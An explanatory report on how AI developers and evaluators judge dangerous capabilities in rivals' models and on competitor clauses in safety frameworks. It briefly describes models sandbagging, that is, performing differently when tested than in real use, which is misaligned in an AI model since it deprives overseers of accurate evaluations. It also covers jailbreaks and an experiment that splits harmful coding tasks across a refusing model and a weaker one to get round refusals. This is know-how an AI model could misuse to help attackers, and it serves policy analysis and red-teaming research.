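# How AI labs and outside evaluators judge dangerous capabilities in rival models

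## What it means to judge a rival's model

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Many of these companies also publish a safety framework, a policy that links the test results to the protections the company will put in place. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some of them allow the company to change its own protections because of what a competitor has released. To do so, the company must judge a model that it did not build and usually cannot inspect.

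Suppose a lab runs a chatbot that blocks requests for help with pathogens. Its staff come to believe that a competitor has released a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon and has few safeguards to prevent this. The lab's blocks cost money and slow its releases, and they may not protect anyone if an attacker can use the competitor's model instead. Whether they still help depends on several things the lab doesn't know for certain, starting with whether the competitor's model can do what the staff believe.

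### Capability thresholds and safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says in its policy that it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That help is measured against the tools available to the novice in 2021, before today's chatbots.

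The Critical level for cyberattacks is much more demanding. With suitable tools, a model at this level can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human guidance. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. These definitions date from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

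Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), and monitor accounts for misuse. They also protect the model's weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level in biology needs strong safeguards against misuse before the public can use it.

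Companies define their thresholds differently, so a rival's announcement that its model is below "the threshold" may concern a different ability from the one the assessing lab has in mind. OpenAI's biological threshold is about creating a threat, while Anthropic's policy in 2025 referred to creating or obtaining a weapon and also deploying it. Google DeepMind (2025) has its own "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

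A capability threshold is also only a proxy for risk. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares that figure with current practice in AI. A capability threshold includes no such number. It describes what a model could help someone do, but not how many people would try or what other obstacles they would face.

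Even a developer with full access to its own model can struggle to tell whether the model meets a dangerous-capability threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) stated that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies did something similar that year because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

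A developer that is unsure whether its own model has a dangerous capability has reason to add safeguards. Doubt about a rival's model can instead give it a reason to remove safeguards, if it treats "we cannot rule it out" as "the rival has crossed the threshold."

### Marginal risk and its baselines

The argument for removing safeguards depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. The size of that risk depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, a novice who sets out to make a pathogen succeeds 1 time in 100 without AI, 3 times with a 2023 model, 4 times with the lab's previous model, and 6 times with a competitor's current model. The lab's new model, without safeguards, would also raise the figure to 6. Its marginal risk is 5 percentage points compared with no AI, 3 compared with the 2023 model, 2 compared with the lab's previous model, and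 zero compared with the competitor's model.

All four baselines are in use or under discussion. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, supports measuring marginal risk in general, partly because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is so hard to estimate, but raises concerns about using competitors as the baseline. In the example, the marginal risk relative to the competitor is zero, even though the novice succeeds six times as often as he would without AI.

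A competitor baseline also moves each time somebody releases a stronger or less protected model. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company adds little risk compared with its peers while the total risk rises unnoticed. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this by using a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that, for many risks, it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether that means a company's own systems or only those of its competitors. The paper argues that including models competitors are merely expected to release would be worse, since each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. It also advises stating any increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise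 in deaths from shark attacks.

### Three questions

A lab that wants to use a competitor's model as its baseline has to answer three questions, which Williams and colleagues set out as steps:

1. Can the model do the dangerous thing?
2. What safeguards does it have, and are they really weaker than the lab's own?
3. Would weakening the lab's own safeguards leave the total risk about where it is?

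Most public argument about rival models is about their capabilities. But a model may be quite capable of helping with a pathogen and also have safeguards as good as the lab's, in which case an attacker gains nothing by switching to it.

Safeguards may be even harder to judge from outside than capabilities. Developers keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons. A user whose request is refused can't tell what other safeguards exist, and two companies may use different techniques to reach the same level of protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

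Answering the other two questions doesn't settle the one about total risk. A terrorist may not know which model is the most capable and may use the best-known one. If that is the lab's, loosening its safeguards helps him, whatever the competitor has done. Some harms also grow with the number of users. Two popular chatbots that give bad medical advice reach more people than one does. The harm from misjudging total risk depends on how many attackers would switch models and how capable the lab's own model is.

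### What an assessor can see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three aspects of access: how deeply an evaluator can get into the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the evaluator has. The scheme is meant for outside evaluators. Competitors are in a weaker position, but much of it applies to them too.

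Anyone can read a developer's public statements. A model card (the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting tests and safeguards), a research paper or a press release can show which tests the developer ran and what it chose to report. These documents may be incomplete, may rest on tests that nobody can compare with those of the lab judging the model, and may exaggerate or understate what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues point to developers that report results only with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody got round them.

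The next step is to open an account and use the service as an ordinary customer would. If the assessor gets real help with a weapon, the model is capable of giving it and the safeguards failed to prevent it. A failed attempt is much less informative, because the safeguards may be hiding what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for a statistically sound conclusion. This test also comes late, since the model is already on the market.

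Some developers give evaluators a version of the model with the safeguards off. It may be a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or the normal model with its classifiers disabled. Evaluators can then estimate the upper limit of what the model can do, and compare it with the safeguarded version to see how much the safeguards were blocking. Access to the model's written-out reasoning helps them distinguish a refusal or a poor effort from real inability. Even with this access, they can't be certain that a dangerous ability is absent, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests and the results depend on their skill in asking. Time is also short. Outside evaluators had one week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate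 for most evaluations.

An assessor needs no permission to study an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. He can retrain the model on material he chooses, look at its internal activity while it works, and alter that activity to draw out abilities that prompting had not revealed. He also has to judge safeguards differently, because filters on the developer's servers do not come with the download, and a user can train the model's refusals away. He cannot tell from the weights what data the developer trained on or what it found in its own tests.

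The developer's internal records can fill that gap, though their value depends on the quality of the developer's testing. They include the make-up of the training data, full test reports with transcripts, and measurements of how often the safeguards fail. An outsider needs the transcripts to check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test, and otherwise has to take the developer's word. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but Charnock and colleagues class such yes-or-no disclosures as minimal.

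A competitor will rarely see such records, because they hold trade secrets along with safety data. Charnock and colleagues worry that even independent evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. So unless the rival agrees to a joint test, a lab judging a closed model (one that outsiders can reach only through its developer's service) must rely on public statements and an ordinary user account.

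### Elicitation, and why a refusal proves little

At any level of access, the result depends on elicitation, which means the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training an evaluator uses to bring out the most a model can do. The same model may fail a hacking task when it can only answer in text, but succeed when it can run code, see the error and try again. An evaluator who tests a rival's model with a basic set-up may therefore underestimate what it can do.

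When a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the evaluator learns only that its training to refuse worked on that request. The model may still have the knowledge, and somebody may later extract it by finding a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past the refusal, or by retraining a downloaded copy. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for dangerous-capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

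Some published thresholds don't separate a model's ability from its safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a policy from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, which said that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry to be deployed. A rival who reads that xAI has met this criterion learns something about the model's safeguards but almost nothing about its ability.

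A model may also sandbag, which means performing differently in a test than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. So when a rival's model fails a test, there are at least four possible explanations: it refused, the elicitation was poor, it was sandbagging, or it can't do the task. Only the last explanation supports the verdict that the model is below the threshold.

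### Overestimates and underestimates

An overestimate, or false positive, is the judgement that a rival's model has crossed a threshold when it has not. In the example of the lab with the pathogen blocks, the staff overestimate the competitor's model, and the lab removes its blocks. If the lab's own model can help a beginner make a weapon, the lab has given attackers a capable, poorly guarded model that they didn't have before. Underrating a rival's safeguards can do the same damage, even when the lab is right about the ability of the rival's model.

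An underestimate, or false negative, is the judgement that a rival's model has not crossed a threshold when it has. The dangerous model then stays in use, and nobody presses its developer for better safeguards. Governments and the people who defend computer networks or watch for outbreaks get no warning. If the model is open-weight, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded, even after the mistake is discovered.

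An underestimate can also spread from one company to another. Under its framework, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that its own model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on the relevant public tests than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitively below that threshold. If those evaluators missed a capability in the outside model, G42 may miss the same capability in its own.

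Shallow testing tends to produce underestimates because refusals and failed attempts are hard to interpret, while a developer's boasts about its new model tend to produce overestimates. Charnock and colleagues think more access and more time should reduce both errors. The assessor would still have its own interest in the answer. Williams and colleagues expect companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate those of competitors, and they expect commercial pressure to make this worse. A lab that finds its safeguards expensive also has a motive to believe that a rival has already made them pointless.

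## Company policies that let a rival's model change a lab's safeguards

Several companies have written an exception into their safety frameworks for cases where they have promised safeguards but think a rival has made them pointless. This exception, called a competitor clause, lets a rival's conduct change the safeguards that a developer requires of itself. When Williams and colleagues reviewed the field in October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to the risk of their models relative to those of competitors.

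### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI added its clause on rival models in the "Marginal risk" section of the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The clause applies if another leading developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that such a system could significantly raise the risk of severe harm in the world, and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

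The thresholds are OpenAI's, so a rival's statement about its own model doesn't settle whether the model meets them. The list of changes at the end of the framework refers to a system that OpenAI "would assess as having High or Critical capability". The trigger also covers models that a rival has developed but not released, which people outside that company may never have used.

OpenAI may act only if it can "rigorously confirm" that all this has happened. It does not define that phrase, but its tests of its own models give some idea of what rigour would involve. It tests a version that almost never refuses, using the highest settings and the best available tools. It runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance, and may follow them with "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. OpenAI could do much of this with a rival's open-weight model. With a closed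 model, it would need the rival to supply a version without refusals, unless it managed to get working help with a weapon through an ordinary account.

Confirming that the rival's safeguards are weaker would be harder. In its list of changes, OpenAI calls repeating capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach" to judging safeguards, but an outsider with an account can do little else. OpenAI suggests other measures for its own safeguards, including how often jailbreaks turn up in real use, how quickly staff fix a known one, and how many accounts a tester can open before anyone notices. A rival would keep most of those figures private.

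If OpenAI does confirm the facts, it may adjust its safeguards on three conditions:

- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to validate this claim.

The condition on overall risk covers only severe harm, which under OpenAI's definition means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. An increase in smaller harms would not count against the change. OpenAI also doesn't say how large an increase is "meaningful".

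A public acknowledgement would give outsiders a chance to object, but the clause does not require OpenAI to name the rival or publish the evidence against it.

OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's to avoid what it calls a "race to the bottom on safety". If the rival's safeguards are weak, though, the promise allows OpenAI to weaken its own a lot. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 in every 100 serious attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 20 (the figures are invented). OpenAI could cut its figure to 25 and still keep the promise. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent that, and it depends on OpenAI's own estimate.

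The permission covers only the area in which the rival has crossed the threshold. A rival's model with dangerous hacking capabilities would not justify weaker protection against biological misuse. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The clause also covers rivals with Critical models, but it is unclear whether such a model would let OpenAI resume development before specifying those safeguards.

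OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, advises on safeguards. It may ask outside experts for an opinion but does not have to. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

A rival's model can influence OpenAI's safeguards even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". To do so, it reviews other companies' released models that have crossed the thresholds, along with "any public evidence" of their safeguards. The clause's conditions don't apply to this review, so OpenAI doesn't have to confirm anything rigorously, announce anything or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI may intend the review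 to inform decisions within its normal requirements, and only the clause to change those requirements. But the normal requirement is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and what counts as sufficient could easily depend on the baseline. If OpenAI overestimated how dangerous a rival's model was, it might then weaken its own safeguards with no public sign of it.

OpenAI may change this wording. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 version, calls the framework a living document. That version was still in force in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI was judging Astra against the Preparedness Framework on 7 August. According to a press report that month, the company was rewriting it.

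OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra met that threshold by 1 September, but no new version seems to have appeared by early October. It is not known whether OpenAI will keep the clause.

### Anthropic's exceptions of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first company to publish a framework of this kind. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, dealt with the more extreme risks from AI and included an exception for rivals, which Williams and colleagues quote. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was building up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless somebody stopped it, and AI would help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government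 authorities.

To meet this test, Anthropic would have needed to conclude that a rival was close to causing a disaster, and to believe that its own AI could help prevent it. It would not have been enough for a competitor to have a similar model and weaker safeguards.

The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), was much more permissive. It took effect that October and repeated the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place, but a new footnote qualified that commitment. The footnote remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the policy changed direction.

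Under the footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without safeguards equivalent to those Anthropic required, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that lowering its safeguards would then add little risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

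OpenAI's later clause is stricter than Anthropic's footnote in several ways. The footnote let Anthropic act on a forecast about a rival without rigorous confirmation, and Anthropic did not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. However, Anthropic attached the footnote to its rules for changing the policy, which required board approval and publication of the new text before it took effect. If lowering the safeguards counted as a policy change, outsiders would have known about it in advance.

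The 2025 version also set detailed evidence requirements for Anthropic's own models, but nothing comparable for judging that a rival had crossed a threshold. To show that one of Anthropic's models was below a threshold, staff had to identify the likely ways of causing harm, run tests, try to bring out the model's abilities with its safety training removed, and forecast how much further work might improve the results. If they could not show this, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

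### Version 3.0 and the collective action problem

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each party's best efforts achieve little unless the others make them too. Anthropic argues that the total risk of a catastrophe depends on every developer. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

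The problem is real, but it justifies carrying on only if Anthropic's work at the front of the field reduces risk by more than its models add, and if a pause would not persuade others to follow. Anthropic itself judges how useful its work is, much as it judges its rivals.

The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to carry out the plans regardless of what other developers do. It will promote the recommendations but does not commit to following them on its own.

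Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons. These include classifiers, controls on which users are exempt from the classifiers, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security for the model's weights. The old footnote could have allowed Anthropic to lower these protections because a rival's model was poorly guarded, but Version 3.0 contains no such exception for them.

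Anthropic now promises less at higher levels of capability. Under its 2025 policy, if one of its models could dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic had to protect the weights at least against theft by states. Version 3.0 only recommends that the industry adopt security of roughly that strength. Anthropic's own plans for that point include detailed logging of its AI development and research projects on ambitious forms of security, but not a promise to reach the recommended level.

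*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund, describes a reversal in Anthropic's policy. The company used to start from a high level of safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if other companies raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The review appeared on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which also published the brief by Williams and colleagues.

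The two policies can lead to the same result. Under either, Anthropic should protect its weights against states if every serious competitor does, and could settle for less if a careless competitor is level with it. The policies differ when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing. Under the old policy, the strong requirement stayed unless Anthropic made a finding about a rival that allowed it to lower its safeguards, whereas now the weaker level stays unless Anthropic makes a finding that requires it to raise them. This uncertainty may well be common, since developers keep so much about closed models private.

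### What Anthropic needs to know about its rivals

Appendix A of version 3.0 sets out the cases in which competitors can raise Anthropic's obligations. Anthropic calls these commitments high-level and limited. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a case applies and will have to use its "best judgment".

Two of the three cases concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research. In version 3.0, the test was whether the model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

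| Case | Evidence about rivals | Commitment | Will Anthropic delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors who have a highly capable model, or will soon develop one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it can do so |
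| "General upleveling" | Strong evidence that a competitor has a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic commits to the strict standard regardless of its competitors' safeguards only when it has a lead. It does not define a "significant" lead or "soon." If a competitor caught up during a delay, the commitment would lapse, even if Anthropic still had no strong argument that its model was safe.

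Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to develop highly capable models, and one competitor has excellent safeguards while the other has poor ones. Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay would apply. One applies only if Anthropic has a lead, and the other only if all its competitors have strong safety measures, so a single careless developer is enough to rule it out. Anthropic might still have to try to copy a particular safeguard from the careful competitor.

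These judgements are partly forecasts, because a competitor that will soon develop a highly capable model may still be training it. Anthropic would then have no model card to read and could not sign up to test the model.

If Anthropic overestimates a competitor and wrongly concludes that the competitor is about to catch up, the commitment that comes with a lead no longer applies. If that competitor also has weak safeguards, Anthropic no longer has to match the others either. If Anthropic underestimates a competitor, it would hold back in the belief that it was ahead while a less careful developer overtook it, which is the outcome Anthropic warns about in its collective action argument. Anthropic guards mainly against underestimates by asking for "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, so it has no duty to wait when it is unsure of its lead.

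The policy defines a highly capable model by its research capabilities, so a competitor's model doesn't qualify by being able to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, though that ability may matter elsewhere in the policy. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If it concludes that AI systems such as its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models pose the risk anyway, it must describe what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and how that affected its decision. It must also discuss the benefits of continuing and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

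If the argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The Trust is an outside body that advises on changes to the policy. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. A competitor's model can still help Anthropic justify a release, but the company has to explain its reasoning in writing.

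### Changes since version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. According to the summaries in Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), version 3.1 (2 April) clarified that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 (29 April) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside review of the Risk Reports. Version 3.3 (26 May) changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon. None of these summaries includes a change to the commitments about competitors.

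Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still contains the collective action argument and refers to Appendix A. But the threshold for automated AI research has become more detailed since February, and a model can now meet it in two ways. Anthropic intends this threshold to match its definition of a highly capable model.

One condition is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is that AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automated research. This would require Anthropic to see or expect progress at double both the normal rate and the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

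"Double" here means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold improvement overall. A year at double the rate would therefore bring roughly an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), rather than an 18-fold one.

Either test would be hard to apply to a competitor. The test about replacing staff refers to Anthropic's own models and researchers. An outsider might notice that a competitor's models were improving much faster than before, but could not easily tell whether automated research was the cause. More staff or more computing power could have the same effect, and the competitor holds the records needed to tell these causes apart.

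### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The other four companies' policies give competitors a less explicit role. Williams and colleagues collected the wording of these policies in October 2025, and some of it may have changed since. Google DeepMind, for one, revised its framework in April 2026.

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. In the second, published in February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It dropped that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision that it might adjust the recommended security for a model's weights if the model's capabilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Its reasoning, which resembles Anthropic's, is that some safeguards have much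 less social value unless all the relevant developers adopt them.

At Meta, other models affect whether the company's own model reaches a threshold. Meta's model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies have equally dangerous models, neither may count as critical, because an attacker could use the other. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. If Meta did apply it literally, overestimating a competitor's model could put Meta's own model below the threshold, and Meta would never require the corresponding safeguards.

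Microsoft also makes the comparison while assessing a model, by considering how much the model adds to the tools and information already available, "including currently available open-weights models". Open-weights models are the easiest of competitors' models for outsiders to judge.

Amazon's wording is the vaguest. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, the company asks whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues think "existing tools" might include other companies' models.

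Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic judged its models' biological abilities against the online resources available in 2023. OpenAI's framework also used a baseline fixed in the past. A competitor's new release can't change such a comparison, though it may affect how the company responds to the result.

None of the six companies gives cost as a reason in its framework. Williams and colleagues suspect cost is still a factor, because safeguards take time and money and a company that skimps on them may gain an advantage. They add that high standards can also benefit a company by attracting customers and staff and preparing it for future regulation.

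### GovAI's verdict on version 3.0

Williams and Freund at first viewed Anthropic's rewrite rather negatively, mainly because the company no longer promised or implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model that poses unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning, and might have pushed governments to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report and then defending the release would not have the same effect.

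They were less troubled than some other critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and because the footnote about competitors had always been an "escape clause". They concede that many people understood the old promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

They also fear that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. If the problem is collective action, they argue, Anthropic's own logic requires it to campaign harder for regulation than it has. They would have liked more commitments that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. Outside review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic will still mostly be assessing its own work.

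Williams and Freund's opinion improved when they compared the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but by its own account it would then have lost its place in safety research. It could have kept the promise and then used the footnote, but that would have given it a motive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. The third option was to drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. Williams and Freund prefer this to keeping commitments that the company would not honour in practice.

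According to the review, Anthropic had another reason for the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has explained the company's reasoning in a post. Under the old policy, finding that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to make that finding. If such an incentive can distort a company's judgement of its own model, when it has all the test results, it could surely distort its judgement of a rival's.

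Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards at similar cost, since it might lead companies to compete to improve their safeguards. They also point out that Anthropic has not reduced any protection already in place. They think whether the rewrite does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

Their objection to the old footnote still applies to parts of the new policy. Anthropic can cite competitors' models to justify a release, and it gains by finding that its marginal risk is small. It also has a new motive to doubt its own lead, because a clear lead may oblige it to wait. The written comparison with competitors and the board's approval make a self-serving judgement easier to spot, but the board will depend largely on Anthropic's staff for information about competitors.

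### Use of the clauses so far

No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause, and neither GovAI publication describes a case. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. OpenAI would have had to publicly acknowledge using its clause, and it does not seem to have done so.

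Rivals can also affect a decision in less visible ways. When Microsoft compares its model with open-weight models, or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' releases, the comparison is one part of an internal assessment. A rival's model could already have changed the outcome of such a decision without anyone outside the company knowing.

The policies also give a company very little guidance on how to judge a rival. In October 2025 Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how a company would assess a competitor's capabilities, its safeguards or the effect on total risk, although a mistake about any of them could make matters worse. Anthropic's later version 3.0 policy requires the company to publish some of its comparisons, but it doesn't specify a method or a minimum set of tests. OpenAI does name a source for its routine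 reviews, the "public evidence" of a competitor's safeguards, but much of that evidence comes from the competitor.

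## How an overestimate of a rival can raise total risk

A developer that weakens its safeguards because of a rival can argue that this makes little difference, since attackers could already get help from the rival's model and blocking them elsewhere costs money and protects nobody. Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable and cite a partial precedent in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people sometimes treat the risk from one more as fairly low. Those laboratories, unlike AI developers, work under strict regulation. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

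The argument also assumes that the developer has judged the rival correctly.

### Mistakes about the rival

A lab can overrate a rival's abilities or underrate its safeguards. Either mistake can lead the lab to give attackers a capable, poorly guarded model they didn't have before, as in the earlier example of the pathogen blocks.

A lab that gets both of these right must still estimate the effect on total risk. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's old footnote gives a figure for an acceptable increase, so the lab has to choose one, then work out which safeguards it can relax and how far.

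If a lab is 80% sure of each of three judgements, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 51%.

### When matching a rival leaves misuse unchanged

Williams and colleagues list conditions under which a lab could weaken its safeguards to match those of an equally capable rival without adding to the risk of deliberate misuse. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

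They question the condition about awareness. Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and attackers may not learn that AI can help them until the lab lowers its safeguards. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change, but attackers could learn from the announcement that at least two capable models now have weaker protection.

Switching is probably easy in most cases, though moving from a closed model to an open-weight one may be harder. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. But OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices. A novice who couldn't set up such a model himself can quickly open an account with a popular chatbot, so the chatbot's safeguards may still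 stop him. Those safeguards would stop fewer people if somebody offered the open-weight model, without safeguards, as an ordinary online service.

Williams and colleagues think the condition about combining models is unlikely to hold, and they cite an experiment from 2024.

### An experiment on combining models

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired strong models that refused harmful requests with weaker ones that didn't. An attacker can often split a harmful job into a difficult but innocent part for the strong model and an easy but malicious part for the weak one, and so never needs to get round a refusal.

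In one test, models had to produce working code with a deliberately planted security flaw. The 300 tasks combined each of 100 programming questions with three possible flaws. A version of Claude 3 wrote sound code, and a weaker open model then added the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the result ran and contained the flaw. Working alone, Claude 3 Opus scored 0% because it refused, and Llama 2 70B scored about 3% at best because it lacked the skill. Together they succeeded 43% of the time.

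The gain varied a lot between pairs. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%. With the smallest Claude model, Mixtral did no better than alone. In a separate test on hacking scripts, Mixtral went from 11% to 22% with Opus.

The tasks were synthetic, no security expert checked the code, and all the models are now old. Jones and colleagues didn't try very hard to jailbreak the strong models, so a good jailbreak might have worked better than combining models on some tasks.

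The experiment supports Williams and colleagues only indirectly. They are worried about two capable models that both lack safeguards, whereas Jones and colleagues combined a capable model that had safeguards with a weak one that didn't. The results show that models can make up for each other's weaknesses, but not how much a second, equally capable model without safeguards would add. A lab that wants to drop its refusals could even cite the results in its favor, since refusals did not prevent Claude from contributing.

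But an evaluator may also underestimate a rival by testing its model alone. The model may fall below a capability threshold in that test and still take an attacker past the threshold when the attacker combines it with another company's model. Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations, and testing again whenever a new model comes out.

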